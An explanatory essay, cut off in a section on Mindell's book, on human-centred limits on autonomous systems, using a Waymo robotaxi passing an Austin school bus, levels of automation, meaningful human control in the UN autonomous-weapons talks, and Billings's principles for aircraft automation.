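# Keeping people involved in autonomous systems: the arguments for and against human-centred limits

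## What autonomy and human control mean

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions for some period without a person directing each one. Robotaxis, autopilots, some drones and missiles, and software agents that write and run code are all autonomous to different degrees. The people who build, buy and regulate such machines must decide how much independence to allow them. Many favour human-centred limits, which are rules or design features that restrict a machine's independence so that a person stays informed, able to intervene or in charge. A driverless taxi in Texas is a good first example of what "autonomous" and "in control" mean in practice.

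On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software then sent a remote-assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Four human drivers had already gone past, and a fifth followed the taxi. There was no crash.

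Waymo's position is that the software was in control of the taxi. The company wrote in *Fleet response* (2024) that its driving system "is in control of the vehicle at all times", and added in *Advice, not control* (2026) that the system can use or reject remote workers' suggestions. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, takes the same position. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that its trucks act on a suggestion only if and when they can do so safely. US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven such companies, and his staff were not persuaded. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* points out that every company promised its software would ignore dangerous advice, but that the software in Austin followed it.

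Both sides have a point. The worker could not steer or brake, and the software could in principle have rejected the answer. But the software sent the question because it had not resolved the matter itself, so its power to reject the answer meant little. One could also argue that the engineers at Waymo were in control, because they decided that the software should ask when it was unsure about a bus and that a "No" should be enough for the car to drive on.

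### Independence in a task

Waymo rates the car at Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. The NTSB describes a Level 4 vehicle as one that handles all of the driving without human intervention, but only within specific areas or conditions. Engineers call these conditions (place, weather, speed, task) the operating domain. Outside that domain, the same car with the same software has practically no autonomy.

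Autonomy is independence in a given task under given conditions, so a machine as a whole does not have a fixed amount of it. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, similarly defines automation as the "independent accomplishment of a function" that a human formerly carried out. An autopilot that holds an airliner's height and heading across an ocean is highly independent in that function, but it does not choose the destination.

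The best-known attempt to grade this independence comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), whose *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* reviewed ways of running remote submersibles and their mechanical arms. They were interested in supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine and monitors it rather than operating it directly. Their laboratory at MIT was building an arm of this sort. The operator could teach it the steps for unscrewing a nut, press a button to run the program, and take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

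Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation for decisions. In the summary that most later writers use, the person does everything without help at level 1. At level 5 the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out. At level 10 it decides and acts while ignoring the person. Levels 7 to 9 differ mainly in how much the computer tells the person afterwards.

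Designers complained that the scale did not help them choose a level. In his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan replies that this was never the original report's purpose, which was to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The scale succeeded in that, but its weakness is that it still gives one number to a job with several parts.

Sheridan himself helped to fix this. In 2000 he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each of these four functions to its own level. The taxi shows why the division is useful. Here is roughly who does what in three situations, based on the NTSB's account and Waymo's own descriptions.

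| Function | Ordinary street | School bus in Austin | Confusing construction site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Car's sensors | Car's sensors | Car's sensors |
| Analysing it | Software | Software, with a remote worker answering one question | Software, with a remote worker saying which lane the cones close |
| Deciding | Software | Software, using the worker's answer | Software, sometimes choosing whether to follow a path the worker proposes |
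| Acting | Software | Software | Software |

No single level fits the middle column. Level 5 is wrong because the software asked a person a factual question instead of proposing an action for approval. Level 10 is wrong because the person's answer changed what the car did. At the construction site, a person may suggest a path, and the software accepts or discards it. This is level 5 with the roles swapped, which none of the ten levels covers.

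### In, on and out of the loop

Lawyers, soldiers and engineers more often use cruder terms for a person's role when the machine acts. A person is in the loop if the machine cannot act until that person approves. A person is on the loop if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop if none of them could intervene in time.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, apply these terms to power grids and other infrastructure. Balancing electrical load within milliseconds has to run with people out of the loop because they cannot react that fast. Routine maintenance monitoring suits a person on the loop. Restoring service after a failure, where an error could do great harm, calls for a person in the loop to approve it first. They regard the line between "in" and "on" as the crucial one. It matters because only a machine that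 needs approval will stop if the person is distracted or absent.

A difficulty with the supervisor's job has been known since at least 1983, when the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Waymo says its remote assistance workers do not continuously monitor any car or group of cars and only respond to requests, so on an ordinary street none of them is on the loop. The worker in Michigan entered the loop for one question. Waymo describes this work as advice without control, but it also has a US-based Event Response Team for crashes and safety incidents. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that this team could move a stopped vehicle. One fleet can thus combine several arrangements. Sharma and Pursiainen expect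 infrastructure systems to do the same, switching between modes or running several at once.

### Control during operation and control beforehand

Sharma and Pursiainen also describe a person "in command", who sets the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds within which a machine then works. That person may not be present when the machine acts. This kind of control is easy to miss in the loop vocabulary, but the engineer John McDermid puts it at the centre of the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019). People can control a machine operationally, by stepping in while it runs, or beforehand, by designing and testing it and judging whether it is safe, legal and well enough understood to run.

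A person needs time, knowledge and skill to intervene in an autonomous system. McDermid insists that this knowledge come from somewhere other than the machine. A judge who receives a computer's sentencing recommendation, for example, can also draw on case law. Someone who knows only what the system reports may click "OK" to whatever appears on the screen and have only the illusion of control.

The Austin worker probably falls somewhere between the judge and the clicker. Waymo's remote staff see live pictures from the car's exterior cameras, which they can rewind, and a graphical model of what the software perceives. All of this comes through the car, but the camera pictures let a person form an independent judgement about a bus. The car had also stopped, so the danger of a hurried answer was smaller than it would have been at speed. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the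 worker answered "No".

McDermid argues that when people cannot step in during operation, they exercise control by deciding whether to deploy the machine, and they need good grounds for confidence before they decide. Some machines can shut down when something goes wrong. Stock exchanges, for example, automatically suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range, and engineers can test whether the mechanism detects trouble and acts fast enough. Other machines have to keep going until they reach a safe fallback, which McDermid calls a minimum risk state. A car may need a few tens of seconds to reach the roadside, while a ship may need several days to reach port. The people who approve a machine should demand more evidence in advance when less can be done to control it during operation.

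Control beforehand can also fail. Waymo issued a software update for the school-bus problem in November 2025. In December it told the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The taxi on East Oltorf Street passed its bus a month later. In November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query, which it uses to check whether a recall was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The regulator's staff can't steer a taxi, but the regulator can take thousands of them off the road, which is more control than the worker in Michigan had.

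### Kinds of limit

Human-centred limits fall into roughly six kinds.

- Decisions reserved to people. May Mobility, another driverless-vehicle company, described one in a letter that Markey's office published together with Interiano's. When a vehicle proposes a driving choice that may take it outside its pre-approved behaviour, remote staff can approve it. The software must validate the staff's guidance as well, so a person's approval does not guarantee the manoeuvre.
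- Required staffing. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, noted that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its Austin cars. A rule obliging it to do so would be a limit of this kind.
- Physical controls. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer got in and drove it clear, as Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported. Without a steering wheel and pedals the officer could not have done it.
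- Limits on speed or scope. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.
- A right to override. An operator who watches an automated maintenance system can take over if the system misreads a physical anomaly.
- A ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

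Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can drive its robotaxis at up to 10 miles per hour. The cap applies to the staff, not to the software, which may go faster.

A law can combine several kinds of control. As Sharma and Pursiainen read it, the European Union's AI Act does not forbid fully automated operation of critical infrastructure, but it requires developers to build high-risk systems so that competent people can oversee them. Where relevant, developers must also include operating constraints that the system cannot override.

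### Whose interests a limit serves

The term "human-centred" is ambiguous about which people a limit should favour. A limit may favour the operator, the user, a bystander, a commander who has to answer for a weapon's use, or the public, and what helps one can hurt another. For example, requiring a commander to approve every shot preserves the commander's authority over the weapon, but the soldiers it is meant to protect have to wait for each approval.

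A civilian example of this occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and its traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person for confirmation first, a safety precaution from the company's early days. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and that the requests piled up. Some cars waited for answers and added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. Waymo responded by giving the software more information about outages so that it could proceed more decisively.

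Waymo's dispute with the Austin school district is similar. CBS News counted at least two dozen violations around school buses, at least four of them after the November update. Waymo replied that none had involved a collision and that it was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers. If Waymo is right, taking its cars off the road for part of the day might increase the risk to pupils by putting more human drivers around the buses. But Waymo is judging its own safety record, and pupils would bear the risk if it were wrong.

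### Four views

There are four broad views on human-centred limits. Many philosophers and lawyers hold that someone can fairly answer for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which is called "meaningful human control". Engineers in a long tradition also favour limits, but because they think machines work best when designed around the people who run them. Others would let a machine act alone wherever it performs better, because a person in the loop adds delay and mistakes. And some think remote or reduced control is unavoidable, because distance, danger or a shortage of staff keeps people away from the machine.

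The dispute over human control is partly about values, and experiments cannot settle whether someone ought to be held responsible for a death. Much of the rest is factual and depends on whether people who oversee a machine catch its errors, and whether a few people can oversee many machines remotely. Cost and schedule have also shaped decisions about crews and controls, sometimes more than safety or principle. The same dispute now arises in offices over software agents, where someone has to decide how much a program may do before it needs a person's approval.

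## The case for human control as a condition of responsibility

The argument that responsibility requires human control has four steps.

1. Someone must be able to answer for a serious harm, such as a death.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. A person can fairly answer for a harm only if they could foresee it and influence whether it happened.
4. Machines that can cause serious harm must therefore stay under enough human control for some person to foresee and influence what they do.

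Control of this quality is called "meaningful human control". Without it, a machine's choice may cause a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, a problem known as a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias described the gap in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He asked who would be to blame if a military robot did something that would normally count as a war crime. He thought the programmers, the commanding officer and the robot itself were all poor candidates, so he concluded that armies should not send such robots to war.

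The claim that someone must answer for every serious harm is more convincing for blame than for compensation. If a driverless car injures a pedestrian, a court may be able to make the manufacturer pay even if nobody there did anything wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some kinds of legal liability require only a causal link. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

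Few people dispute that today's machines cannot be held responsible for what they do. A weapon feels no guilt, and punishing it would achieve nothing. Most of the disagreement is about foresight and influence. A government could make commanders legally responsible for whatever their autonomous weapons do, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think blame without control would be unfair and hard to enforce in court. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who operates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where. But launching a weapon without knowing what it will do is arguably reckless, and people can be to blame for recklessness. If so, the responsibility gap is narrower than Sparrow thought.

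### The dignity argument

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if someone answered for every death. They think it is wrong to let a machine control whether a person lives or dies, however advanced the machine is. The Holy See took this position in 2013. The usual reason is human dignity. A soldier can recognise that the target is a person and decide not to shoot, but a machine only matches sensor readings to a profile.

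The dignity argument would still apply to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, even if a commander accepted full responsibility for it. There might then be no responsibility gap, but a machine would still be choosing whom to kill. The dignity argument also covers fewer machines than the responsibility argument. It does not cover robotaxis, for example, which can kill people but are not given the job of choosing whom to kill.

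In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, denies that machines decide who lives and dies, because they run processes on targeting rules that people have set. Artillery shells do not recognise anyone as a person either, and few people think shells are wrong in principle. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that a gunner chooses where the shell lands, while the user of an autonomous weapon leaves part of that choice open. Mines are a harder case for these defenders because nobody chooses a mine's victim.

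### From a campaign phrase to the UN talks

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group. In a 2013 paper, the group urged the British government to commit to such control "over individual attacks". By May 2014 the phrase had become common in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It was easy to understand and loose enough for governments that disagreed about autonomous weapons to support. In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force.

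By 2025 the treaty's expert group had replaced the phrase in its draft text with "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suspects that some states had come to see the original phrase as too political, but he does not think they rejected the idea behind it.

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted its final report by consensus, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report sets out elements for an international instrument but does not settle its legal form. Campaigners wanted the treaty's review conference in November to go further. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three groups called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

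The conference ended on 21 November without such a mandate. Instead, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign organisation, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was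 still possible.

The Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. The responsibility argument supports a ban on unpredictable weapons because nobody can fairly answer for what they could not foresee. It gives less support to a ban on every weapon that targets people, since some of those might be predictable. That ban depends more on the dignity argument.

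### Tracking and tracing

Article 36 said little about what makes control meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to answer this using a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that a person in the street needs help but be unable to go outside. The phobia does not respond to the reason for going out, so it would be unfair to blame them for staying inside.

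Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act. They propose two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. To do so, it has to get the facts right, even if circumstances change. For example, a targeting system tracks whether children are present if it would report them when they are there and would not report them when they are absent. Software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies failed this test. It did well only because most of the wolves had snow behind them, so it was tracking the snow and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that detects children correctly must also act on that fact as the people responsible have reason to want, for example by holding fire.

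Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly blame them for its effects. This understanding can come well before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when they crash, but we can trace the blame back to their decision to drink.

Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent and well-meaning. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but think its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon, so no single person has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as a responsibility gap.

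On this theory, having a person in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has very little control.

### A car and a weapon

For a self-driving car, the relevant reasons are mostly those behind traffic law, along with some unwritten conventions of the road. A driver's personal interpretation of the rules may not count. The robotaxi that passed a school bus in Austin failed to track one of the relevant reasons. The remote worker's wrong answer does not excuse the failure, because tracking applies to the whole system, including the people who help operate it.

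A single error does not show that Waymo's cars lack meaningful human control, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only a reasonable level of reliability and do not say what that level is. But the cars' repeated school-bus violations in Austin suggest a weakness in tracking. They seem to meet the tracing condition better, since people at Waymo knew about the problem and could presumably expect blame if it continued.

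Designers can also improve tracking by changing where a machine operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were running, which would have had a similar effect.

A weapon launched hours before it strikes is a harder test. Israel's Harpy NG can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours and find and attack enemy radar without further human input. Suppose an officer launches one at dawn over an area with no civilians, and by noon a group of refugees has camped beside a radar. The officer now has a strong reason to call off the attack. If the weapon responds only to radar signals and nobody can recall it, it does not track that reason.

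The result might be different if the officer had limited the flight to half an hour over a place civilians could not reach in that time. A long delay is a problem because the facts can change before the weapon strikes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require the person in control to be close to the attack in time or space. They disagree with writers such as Peter Asaro, who thinks a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

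Tracing depends on what the officer understands. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, wrote that before using an autonomous weapon, a general would have to consider its range and accuracy, whether it could comply with the law where it would be used, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently judge all of this, however carefully they follow official procedures. They therefore reject the scholar Roorda's suggestion that NATO's existing targeting procedures would be enough to keep such weapons under control.

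### From conditions to design

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four properties that are more practical than "tracking" and "tracing", which engineers cannot use directly to build a system.

- The system has an explicit moral operating domain and stays within it. An ordinary operating domain covers what a system can do, and a moral one also covers what it ought to do. A person can use a hammer as a weapon, for example, but should use it for nails.
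- The people and the software have appropriate and compatible representations, so that they are not working from conflicting pictures of the situation or of each other.
- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
- There are explicit links between what the software does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

One of their examples is a car that can usually complete a whole trip by itself. The driver may let go of the wheel but must watch constantly and take over when the car sounds an alert. The manufacturer advertises the car's autonomy, and the car does not check whether the driver is paying attention. This design looks poor on at least two of the four properties. The advertising may lead the driver to overestimate what the car can do, and the driver has a duty to step in without any assurance of being able to. Drivers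 could be blamed for crashes they had little chance of preventing.

It is also unclear what counts as a "reason" in tracking. Several researchers who developed the theory write about the intentions, plans and goals of the people involved, which are motives. Others argue that a system should track good reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action whether or not anyone has noticed them. Motives and good reasons can conflict. A driver who thinks the road is clear has a motive to keep going, but a child hidden behind a parked van is a good reason to stop.

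The original theory of responsibility favours counting only good reasons. People with a severe addiction act on their own desires, so their motives are working normally. If they are not fully responsible, it is because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. But this reading is hard to reconcile with a case from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, in which a commander who wants to carry out an unlawful attack knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's bad reasons. If only good reasons count, the weapon fails the tracking condition, even though the commander is obviously to blame.

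Many consequentialists think that everyone ultimately has the same good reasons. If they are right, knowing which good reasons a system tracks does not help to identify who is responsible for it. Motives would help more, but they are a worse guide for designers, who presumably want a car to stop for a child. One condition may not be able both to guide designers and to assign blame.

### Whether "control" is the right word

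The United States has long objected to the language of human control. It told the UN that a focus on control would "obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges", according to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). It argued that the right amount of human judgement depends on the context, and that a computer may perform some functions better than a person. American policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

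This is a good objection to a rule that someone must approve every attack. It is less effective against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who also think the necessary control varies with context. American policy even resembles tracing in places, since it requires that trained operators can readily understand an autonomous weapon. But "judgement" and "control" still differ, because control also covers what happens after the launch. An officer could show excellent judgement before a launch and then have no influence over a weapon that responds badly to events.

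Others complain that the phrase is vague. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law who wrote the Lieber Institute article, finds two uses of it in Article 36's original paper. In one place it is something that governments should ensure in each attack, and in another it is close to a definition of which weapons to prohibit. States have since tried to be more specific. The UN Secretary-General's report of 2024 listed what they thought people should retain:

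- enough information about the weapon and its surroundings
- the ability to exercise the judgement that the laws of war require
- the ability to limit the types of task and target
- the ability to restrict how long, where and on what scale the weapon operates
- the ability to change its objectives
- the ability to interrupt or deactivate it.

Zamani is not satisfied with this list. He notes, for example, that some munitions cannot be recalled after activation, although it is fairly easy to hold the person who activated them accountable. It is not clear whether such a weapon would fail the test because nobody can interrupt it.

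One reply is to ask who controls what, and at what stage. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides control among three groups. Developers choose training data and design the operator's screen, commanders decide where and for how long to use a weapon, and operators guide it, watch it and can stop it. Governments would then have to specify which of these people makes each judgement. This makes the idea of human control more precise, but it does not settle how much control is enough. Courts have had many cases in which to work out what vague legal standards such as "reasonable care" mean, but there is no comparable record for autonomous weapons.

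Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, blames the word "meaningful" for much of the failure to agree on rules. He thinks it is too vague and too passive, because an operator with "a kill-switch that you'll never touch" can still count as being in control. He prefers "mindful" control, in which the person is present, undistracted and aware of their own biases. A weapon's software could, for instance, make its user check other sources for nearby civilians before approving an attack. Investigators could also ask whether the user had been attentive.

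The check for civilians is a good idea whatever people call it. But the history of the talks counts against his diagnosis. The expert group had dropped "meaningful" from its draft by 2025, yet in 2026 states still could not agree on whether the rules should be binding. The countries that opposed binding rules would probably not have accepted them if the wording had been better. Mindfulness also helps less when the weapon strikes hours after its launch, because an officer who was fully attentive at launch may be asleep by then.

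### Wood's case for weapons that act alone

Wood goes further than the other critics. He argues that an army can permissibly use a weapon that picks and attacks targets without human input or oversight at the time, and that such a weapon can still be under meaningful human control.

He starts from ordinary weapons. Soldiers cannot steer a long-range artillery shell after firing it or supervise every anti-tank mine. They control these weapons by knowing their limits and choosing where and when to use them. Commanders can control an autonomous weapon the same way, and they have more settings to adjust. They can restrict its area of operation, running time and explosives, and set which sensor readings count as a target.

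Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon whose radar, sound and ground-vibration sensors can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander could keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it only at night, when farm vehicles are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be. Each restriction reduces what the weapon could hit by mistake. The commander's choices therefore determine what it can still attack, so Wood says that the weapon extends the commander's will. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for an attack, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks people need to be only in the policy loop.

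If he is right, demanding human control over each attack is a "ban in disguise". It would also forbid some anti-missile defences that have been in use for years, raise few objections, and may have to fire before anyone could approve the shot.

Wood thinks tracking is too strict as well. His office thermostat keeps the room at the temperature he sets. If a colleague with a medical condition visits and needs the room warmer, the thermostat will not respond to that reason. Wood says he still controls the thermostat and is at fault if he forgets to change it. He makes a similar point about someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. The shooter does not control where each bullet lands but does control the gun, and is using it negligently.

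Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can accept much of this. They never required a person to oversee each attack, and they say a system may be under control if it tracks the reasons of the people who deploy it, even if it misses others. They also allow that highly autonomous future weapons could meet both conditions. They disagree with Wood mainly about whether existing weapons and armies are good enough.

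Wood shows that someone can be to blame for harm from a machine that fails to track the relevant reasons. This weakens the claim that every such failure creates a responsibility gap. But if a person firing blindly into the air has meaningful control, then requiring it will not prevent much harm. Other rules would have to protect civilians, such as the legal duties to distinguish them from combatants and to take precautions. Wood accepts that those rules may prohibit some autonomous weapons. He also assumes that users are competent and acting in good faith, and he rules out weapons that keep learning after release, but each of these conditions is hard to meet in a war.

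Wood is more worried about some systems that keep a person in the loop. Software that recommends targets leaves the final decision to an analyst or soldier, but that person may defer to it instead of using their own judgement. The Israeli army has reportedly used two such systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to help identify targets in Gaza. Prompt Media warns against automatically treating them as autonomous weapons, since they support human decisions. Wood, like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, thinks a person's approval alone would not put such a system under meaningful control.

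### A strength or a loophole?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory requires very little moment-to-moment control. Nobody has to watch the machine or be able to stop it, as long as it responds to the right reasons and someone understands both the machine and their own responsibility for it.

This is a strength where constant control would add little. A robotaxi that reliably stops for school buses does not need a person to approve every stop. The theory also directs attention to people with real influence over the machine, such as the engineers who decide what it should do in uncertain situations. Just Security similarly concludes that operators may have the least control of anyone involved, although public debate tends to treat them as the main safeguard.

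But the same flexibility is easy to abuse. Holland Michel notes that, on the broadest view, an engineer exercises some human control by writing part of a weapon's targeting code, even if the weapon later operates autonomously in battle. A government could describe almost any weapon as under human control in this sense. The tracing condition requires only that someone be "in the position to understand" the system, so an army could claim to meet it by giving an officer a manual.

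The loophole is smaller if people have to prove their claims in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must track human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", so an army's assurance that it does should not be enough. Before launching a weapon that will strike hours later, an officer could be required to list the changes that would make the attack wrong, such as the arrival of civilians. For each change, the army would then have to show that the weapon would detect it, that the weapon's limits on time and place made it very unlikely, or that someone could still call the weapon back. If the army could not do this for every change, the officer should not launch.

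## The case for designing machines around the people who run them

An officer who lists in advance the changes that would make an attack wrong can include only those that someone has thought of. Engineers have the same problem. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The pilots could no longer move the surfaces that steer the plane, and they had no procedure for this because the designers had thought it practically impossible. With help from an instructor travelling as a passenger, they worked out how to steer using the thrust of the two remaining engines. They crash-landed at Sioux City, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

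The engineering case for human-centred limits rests on events like this. Designers cannot foresee every condition a machine will meet, and people can cope with some of the conditions designers miss. But people can do so only if they know what the machine is doing and are in practice at running it, so the design has to keep them informed and practised. This argument does not depend on who would be to blame for a crash, so even someone with no interest in responsibility gaps can accept it.

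### Billings's principles

Billings (1991) made an influential version of this argument in the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*. He asked why an airliner needed pilots when automation could already do nearly everything a normal flight requires, and answered that weather is unpredictable and aircraft sometimes fail in ways nobody expected. He cited the Sioux City crash, a 747 that lost a cargo door, and a 737 that lost part of its fuselage over Hawaii. People can pick out a faint signal from noise, reason when they are uncertain, and compare a new problem with old ones.

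Billings's argument only requires that people still handle some failures that the machine does not. It doesn't depend on his 1991 view that computers might never be as flexible as people, which is harder to defend now.

His main principles form a chain.

- To command an aircraft, a person must be involved in running it, either by flying it or by managing the people and machines that do.
- To be involved, the person must be informed, with a steady flow of information about the state and progress of the flight.
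- An informed person must be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail too.
- For monitoring to work, the automation must be predictable. A pilot can spot abnormal behaviour quickly only if they know what normal behaviour looks like.

Billings added that the machine must monitor the pilot, and that each must know what the other intends. He had good reason to want pilots monitored, since they make mistakes. Twice, pilots shut off the fuel to both engines of a twin-engine airliner shortly after take-off, thinking they were operating the electronic engine controls.

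Billings put the pilot in command because, he argued, nobody can be held responsible for something over which they lack full authority, as Dekker recalls in *Human-centred automation for ATM*. But the rest of the chain is useful even to someone who cares only about safety.

Pilots can lose control of an aircraft when they do not know what the automation is doing. *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) describes a China Airlines 747 that lost the use of one engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust with more and more aileron, the control that rolls an aircraft. When it could add no more, it disconnected, and the aircraft rolled over and fell about six miles before the crew recovered. Billings lists this among the cases in which either the automation gave no warning that it was at its limit or the crew did not notice.

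Predictability was a problem when an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Bangalore in 1990. The automation worked as designed, but the pilot seems to have realised too late that it was in a descent mode unsuitable for landing. Airlines responded with new procedures, but Billings doubted that procedures work as well as a design that is harder to misunderstand.

The best evidence for keeping pilots informed is probably the ground proximity warning system, which became standard on US airliners from 1975. It warns pilots that they are about to hit the ground but leaves the escape to them. Crashes of this kind fell sharply after it was introduced. This shows that a machine can make flying much safer without taking over, but not that an automatic escape would have done worse.

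Keeping pilots involved is difficult. Billings liked that an A320 does not begin a programmed descent from cruising height until a pilot enables it, because this keeps the crew aware of what comes next. But he worried that pilots might come to give this consent without much thought. He also thought they would resent and evade tasks that existed only to check that they were awake. One airline had the better idea of giving long-haul crews the tools to keep replanning their flight to save money.

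The term "human-centred" has spread beyond aviation, often with a looser meaning. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 research projects on autonomous technology. Many treated a machine as human-centred because it directly affected people. Only one, on software for ambulance calls, used a method for studying the wider workplace where the machine would be used. By Billings's standards, a machine can meet a human need and still be badly designed for the person who runs it.

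### High automation with high control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers can often aim for high levels of both human control and computer automation. In a 2020 paper and his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he puts the two on separate scales. He rejects the trade-off suggested by Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, in which people lose control as machines gain independence.

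One of his examples is the phone camera. The software focuses, sets the exposure and reduces blur from a shaking hand. The user decides what to photograph, frames it, zooms in and chooses the moment. They can see the likely result before taking the picture, tap the screen to focus on something else, and edit or delete the picture. An old manual camera gave beginners more control over the settings but less over the result, because many of their pictures came out blurred or too dark.

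Shneiderman does not think every device should combine high automation with high human control. An airbag has high automation and low human control because nobody could decide to inflate it in time. Most pianists want to choose the notes themselves, so a piano has high human control and low automation.

The camera is a favourable example for him because the work divides neatly between the user, who has a purpose, and the software, which handles the mechanics. A bad photograph also does little harm. But the division can break down even here. Some phones automatically smooth faces or merge several exposures, and a user who dislikes the effect has to find a way to turn it off. When a person and a machine could both control the same decision, such as how steeply an aircraft may turn, giving one more control can leave the other with less.

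### Mindell's three myths

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, helped develop undersea robots before he wrote *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). In the book, he uses cases from the deep sea, the air and space to argue against three myths about autonomy.

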